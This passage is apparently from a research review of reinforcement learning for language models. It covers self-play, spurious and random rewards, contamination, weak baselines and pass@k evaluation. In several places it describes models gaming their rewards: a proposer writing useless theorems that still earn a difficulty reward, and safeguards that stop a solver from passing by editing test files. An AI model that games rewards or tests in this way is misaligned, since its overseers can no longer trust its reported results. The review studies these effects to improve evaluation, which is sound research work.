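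Without the guide, the proposer produced far more theorems that the solver could learn to prove, but the solver proved fewer of the original ones. More than 80% of the new theorems eventually ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the originals, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. They were hard enough to earn the proposer a reward but useless as practice. Counting solvable new problems would have wrongly ranked the run without the guide higher.

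The share of the original theorems that the solver has proved is a much better measure, because the list is fixed and Lean checks each proof. Bailey and colleagues estimate that this share would level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. The 1.6-point difference is small, though it is above the 1.1 points below which they treat differences cautiously. When the proposer didn't see the unsolved theorems and had no guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

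After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than a 671B model did with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues use this comparison to gauge their method. The result doesn't mean the smaller model is a better prover in general, because it had practised on those same theorems for many rounds, and a theorem counted as solved if any attempt had ever succeeded.

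Liu and colleagues have tried to measure directly whether self-made problems contain anything worth learning. They estimate how much reusable structure a particular model can extract from a set of problems and solutions, which they call learnable information. The model reads the data one piece at a time, training as it goes. Let $P_i(z_i)$ be the probability it gives to token $z_i$ just before training on it, and $P_M(z_i)$ the probability it gives to the same token after all $M$ tokens. The estimate is

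$$\sum_i \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(z_i)}\right)$$

Each term is the drop in the model's surprise at that token, in bits. Suppose the data are strings of zeros and ones:

| Data | Average surprise at first | After training | Learnable information per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Coin flips | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A rule that takes time to learn | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

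Data that are too easy or purely random score low. A model could also lower its prediction error on coin flips by memorising them, so Liu and colleagues use separate data to decide how long to train.

In small experiments with Absolute Zero's three kinds of problem, Liu and colleagues found that problems that involve writing a program from examples contained the most learnable information, and that stronger proposers wrote problems that contained more of it. Over successive rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated instead of growing. They see this as a sign that the loop doesn't sustain improvement by itself. They also say the measure is new, lacks wide validation and can't replace task accuracy, because a model can learn a lot of structure that doesn't help with the task.

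*Socratic-SWE* (2026) similarly objects to rewards based on difficulty, because many programming tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the skill in question. It rewards a proposed task if training on that task would move the solver in the same direction as training that improves its results on validation problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) also rewards the proposer for how its tasks change the solver. When the reward depends on validation problems, measuring progress requires a separate held-out test.

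### Evidence from larger models

Pu and colleagues used one 4-billion-parameter model and one family of tasks, predicting the output of short programs. R-Zero's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Absolute Zero's had at most 14 billion.

The strongest evidence at a larger scale comes from *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which describes a 32B model trained on real software projects. The model first acts as proposer, breaking some code and weakening the tests that would reveal the damage. It then acts as solver and has to repair the code so that the original tests pass. The system accepts a bug only if it makes working tests fail and every changed file contributes to the failure. It also restores the test files before checking a repair, so the solver can't succeed by editing them.

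The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. It also outperformed a model trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe the issues in ordinary language, although the self-play training included no such descriptions.

As in Absolute Zero, the difficulty reward hardly mattered. Wei and colleagues got almost the same results when they rewarded the proposer only for bugs that passed the checks. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the proposer what makes a good bug. The proposer's instructions mattered more. When told simply to introduce bugs, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less than when the proposer was told to remove whole sections of code.

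*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play to questions about long documents, using 12 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and a filter removes questions that the solver can answer without the documents. An answer counts as right if it contains the proposer's reference answer or if the model judges it correct in most of its verdicts, so the reward is only partly independent of the model. Average scores on six outside benchmarks still rose, by 13.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 14.4 for the 14B version and 9.1 for the 32B.

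Newer systems still screen problems before training on them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses solver software to verify the answers to proposed optimisation problems before training on the problems. These projects show that self-play with a filter can work beyond small models and short programs. They are weaker evidence that it works because of the filter, since Wei and colleagues kept their checks in place in every comparison. Their results don't show whether a 32B model would collapse without those checks.

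## Benchmark gains that do not show learning

A separate test is the usual check on a misleading reward curve, but its score can also mislead. In the leaky-filter runs, an average over many tests hid the loss of the skill being trained. A test score can also rise when the model has learned little from the reward. The model may have picked up the expected answer format or seen the questions before, or the rise may be luck.

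### Rewards from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with GRPO and five different rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH500 was 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
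| Wrong | Matching a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin-flip rewards contained no information about which answers were right, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. An engineer who had tried only one of the first three rewards would probably have credited it with the improvement.

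Two other model families, Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, mostly showed little change or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues also retested *TTRL*'s majority-vote method and found that it consistently improved Qwen models but often gave no gain on others. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards not based on correct answers had a much weaker effect on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. They changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

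The paper attributes the gain to a useful habit that training amplified. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with Python to about 96%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this increase would have added only about 10 percentage points, so it probably explains around half of the gain.

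An experiment without training supports part of this account. Forcing the model to begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by almost 22. Python can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH500 score when answers containing Python earned nothing.

### How clipping can favour old habits

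A random reward has an average advantage of zero, so the expected policy gradient is also zero, and it isn't obvious why such a reward would amplify any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far the model moves while it learns from one batch of answers.

GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. With a typical limit of 20%, GRPO stops pushing a rewarded token's probability up once it has risen by more than 20%, and stops pushing a penalised token's probability down once it has fallen by more than 20%. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while the probability stays within these limits. Beyond either limit, only pushes back towards the original probability remain.

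A token that starts with a probability of 85% can't reach the upper clipping limit, because 1.2 times 85% is 102%. Clipping can push its probability back up after a large fall but never back down after a rise. A token that starts at 50% can reach both limits, at 40% and 60%, so it has no such advantage. Over many updates, this could make the model more likely to write what it already tended to write.

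When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, though some runs still improved by chance.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest that the model had already memorized many of the test questions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and solutions, the benchmark is contaminated.

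To look for contamination, they gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether they completed the rest word for word:

| Test | Exact completions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Exact completions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH500 questions, but to only 2% of the newer LiveMathBench questions. This is strong evidence that its pretraining data included many of the MATH500 questions.

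Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Each combined whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in a calculation of up to 20 steps. They trained on 700 problems of a given length and kept 300 for validation. Exact answers were rare because many had long decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit for being close:

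$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true answer and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 10 and the model gives 10.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.025, or 0.725.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on both 5-step and 10-step problems and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems that faded on 10-step problems, and rewarding errors made performance collapse.

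Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the random-reward gains on MATH500. But the new problems also differ from MATH500 in that they test long decimal calculations, at which the model was much weaker, so the result doesn't fully rule out an effect that depends on the model being good at the task.

### What later experiments found

Contamination and clipping could work together. Contamination explains why Qwen gained much more on old tests than on new ones, but not how random rewards bring out memorised answers. Clipping could bring them out by favouring likely tokens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links Qwen's gains to memorisation.

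Evidence on clipping is mixed. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO and PPO with two algorithms, RLoo and REBEL, that follow the policy gradient more closely. With random rewards, performance stayed flat under RLoo and REBEL, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the one it was more likely to choose at the start.

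In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards often improved performance without clipping, and performance could decline when clipping was used. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and by their calculation the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution.

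That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks. Under random rewards, the rest of the update averages to zero, so its total grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates. The total effect of a steady bias from clipping would grow in proportion to the number of updates, and could make up a 17-fold difference in about 300 updates. The runs without clipping are better evidence that clipping isn't necessary.

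Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards damage them less. They measure the damage as the total advantage that correct answers lose compared with accurate rewards. If $n$ of 16 answers are correct, this loss averages $n(16-n)/16$, which is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is all the advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers, so random rewards leave them with none on average. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

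They also report that a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable. This shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of having seen MATH500.

Better evidence against a purely contamination-based account comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated maths problems and two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and one from shortly after the model moved on to more specialised text. Both learned from identical answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

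| Checkpoint | Source of the answers | Accuracy before | Best run after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Later | Earlier checkpoint | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Earlier | Later checkpoint | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Later | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the result depended partly on the model itself. The averages are much lower than the best runs, and nobody could have picked out the best run without an answer key.

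In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still included instructions to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set form. Without the instructions, it never exceeded 23%. The model may have learned to follow those instructions more reliably, since it had no maths problems to learn from.

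The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause of gains from random rewards as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Weak baselines

A gain also depends on how well the starting model performed. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that, without training, a prompt containing meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did.

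Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on questions in the standard chat format, which they had not learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score Qwen2.5-Math-7B already got without that format.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported scores for the starting model that were well below those in Qwen's own publications or standardised tests. In several cases, the starting model, when tested properly, scored higher than the trained model.

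### Tests with 30 questions

When a model scores 50% on one run of a 30-question test, the standard error of that score is about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points, so a 10-point improvement based on one run of each model is weak evidence of progress.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models with the same software, settings suited to each model, and ten runs on each small test. Scores varied with hardware as well as random sampling, and changing the hardware alone moved one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

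Some published gains disappeared. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. The table shows average scores before and after reinforcement learning for five models:

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
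| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on the newer AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Contamination could also contribute, because the model that LIMR and Oat-Zero started from could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions from memory but none of the AIME 2025 questions. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero improved about equally on both tests, which is much better evidence of learning.

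A different model could score higher on another set of 30 questions, so agreement between two separate tests is more convincing than many runs of the same test.

### One attempt or many

Even a real improvement can mean either that the model solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

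Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 5% of the time. Afterwards, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts ($k$) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 69% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has more than doubled the single-attempt score but halved the number of problems the model can solve at all. This resembles the sharpening from majority-vote rewards, except that here the answer that becomes more likely is correct.

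*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

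Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to AIME 2024 problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had a valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass several tests.

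Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't give models fundamentally new reasoning abilities. The improvement in single attempts is still useful, because someone without an answer key can't pick the one right answer out of 256 attempts.

### Replies from longer and broader training

Some researchers argue that the experiments stopped too early. *ProRL* (2025), which *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) cites, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats training as a change in how often a model chooses each strategy, and proves when the set of problems the model can solve in a limited number of attempts grows and when it shrinks.

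*KARL* (2026) reports new abilities in a model trained as an agent. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best score in 16. The paper presents this as evidence of learning beyond sharpening, but greater reliability could produce the same result. If training raised the success rate on every problem from 5% to 50%, the trained model would solve 75% of problems in two attempts, while the starting model would solve 56% in 16. Testing the starting model with hundreds of attempts would give stronger evidence of whether the abilities are new.

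*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) ran this kind of check on 29 grade-school problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B always chose the most likely next token, it got all of them wrong before training and all of them right afterward. With 64 random attempts per problem, the starting model also solved all 29. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, in addition to a much larger effect from formatting.

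If a model runs out of tokens before finishing, training it to write shorter solutions can raise its score without teaching it to solve new problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a newly solved problem as new knowledge only if the starting model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. This test is fairly generous, since a model that could already solve a problem 5% of the time would still fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. Even so, the paper found that training rarely enabled the model to solve new problems.

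The evidence so far suggests that most of the gain in these experiments came from better reliability and formatting. It doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general, because many of the models were small and some of the training runs were short.

### Control runs

*Spurious Rewards* recommends using runs with uninformative rewards as a control. The control should use the same model, questions, algorithm and number of steps as the main run. In the MATH500 experiment, training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4, so only about 8 points clearly depended on the rewards being correct. Results with random rewards vary so much that several such runs are necessary.

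A flat result in the random-reward run doesn't prove that the main run taught reasoning. With an algorithm such as RLOO, random rewards should have no effect on average, but correct rewards could still improve the score just by teaching the model to box its answers. A run that rewards only the format would reveal a gain of this kind.

Researchers can check for memorisation by testing a model on both the benchmark and a set of new problems, before and after training. The new problems should resemble the benchmark's in subject and difficulty. A lower score on the new set may only mean that its problems are harder, but a gain that appears only on the benchmark suggests memorisation.

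To test the starting model fairly, researchers should also look for the prompt that works best for each model, allow enough tokens for a complete answer, and accept equivalent ways of writing it. A few worked examples in the prompt can show a base model the expected format without any training. If these examples close most of the gap with the trained model, the training mainly taught the model to answer in that format.

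Finally, repeating the experiment on several model families shows whether the result depends on one model's tendencies or pretraining data. Testing two Qwen models is a weak check because they may share both. OLMo is especially useful because its training data are public, so researchers can search them for the test questions.
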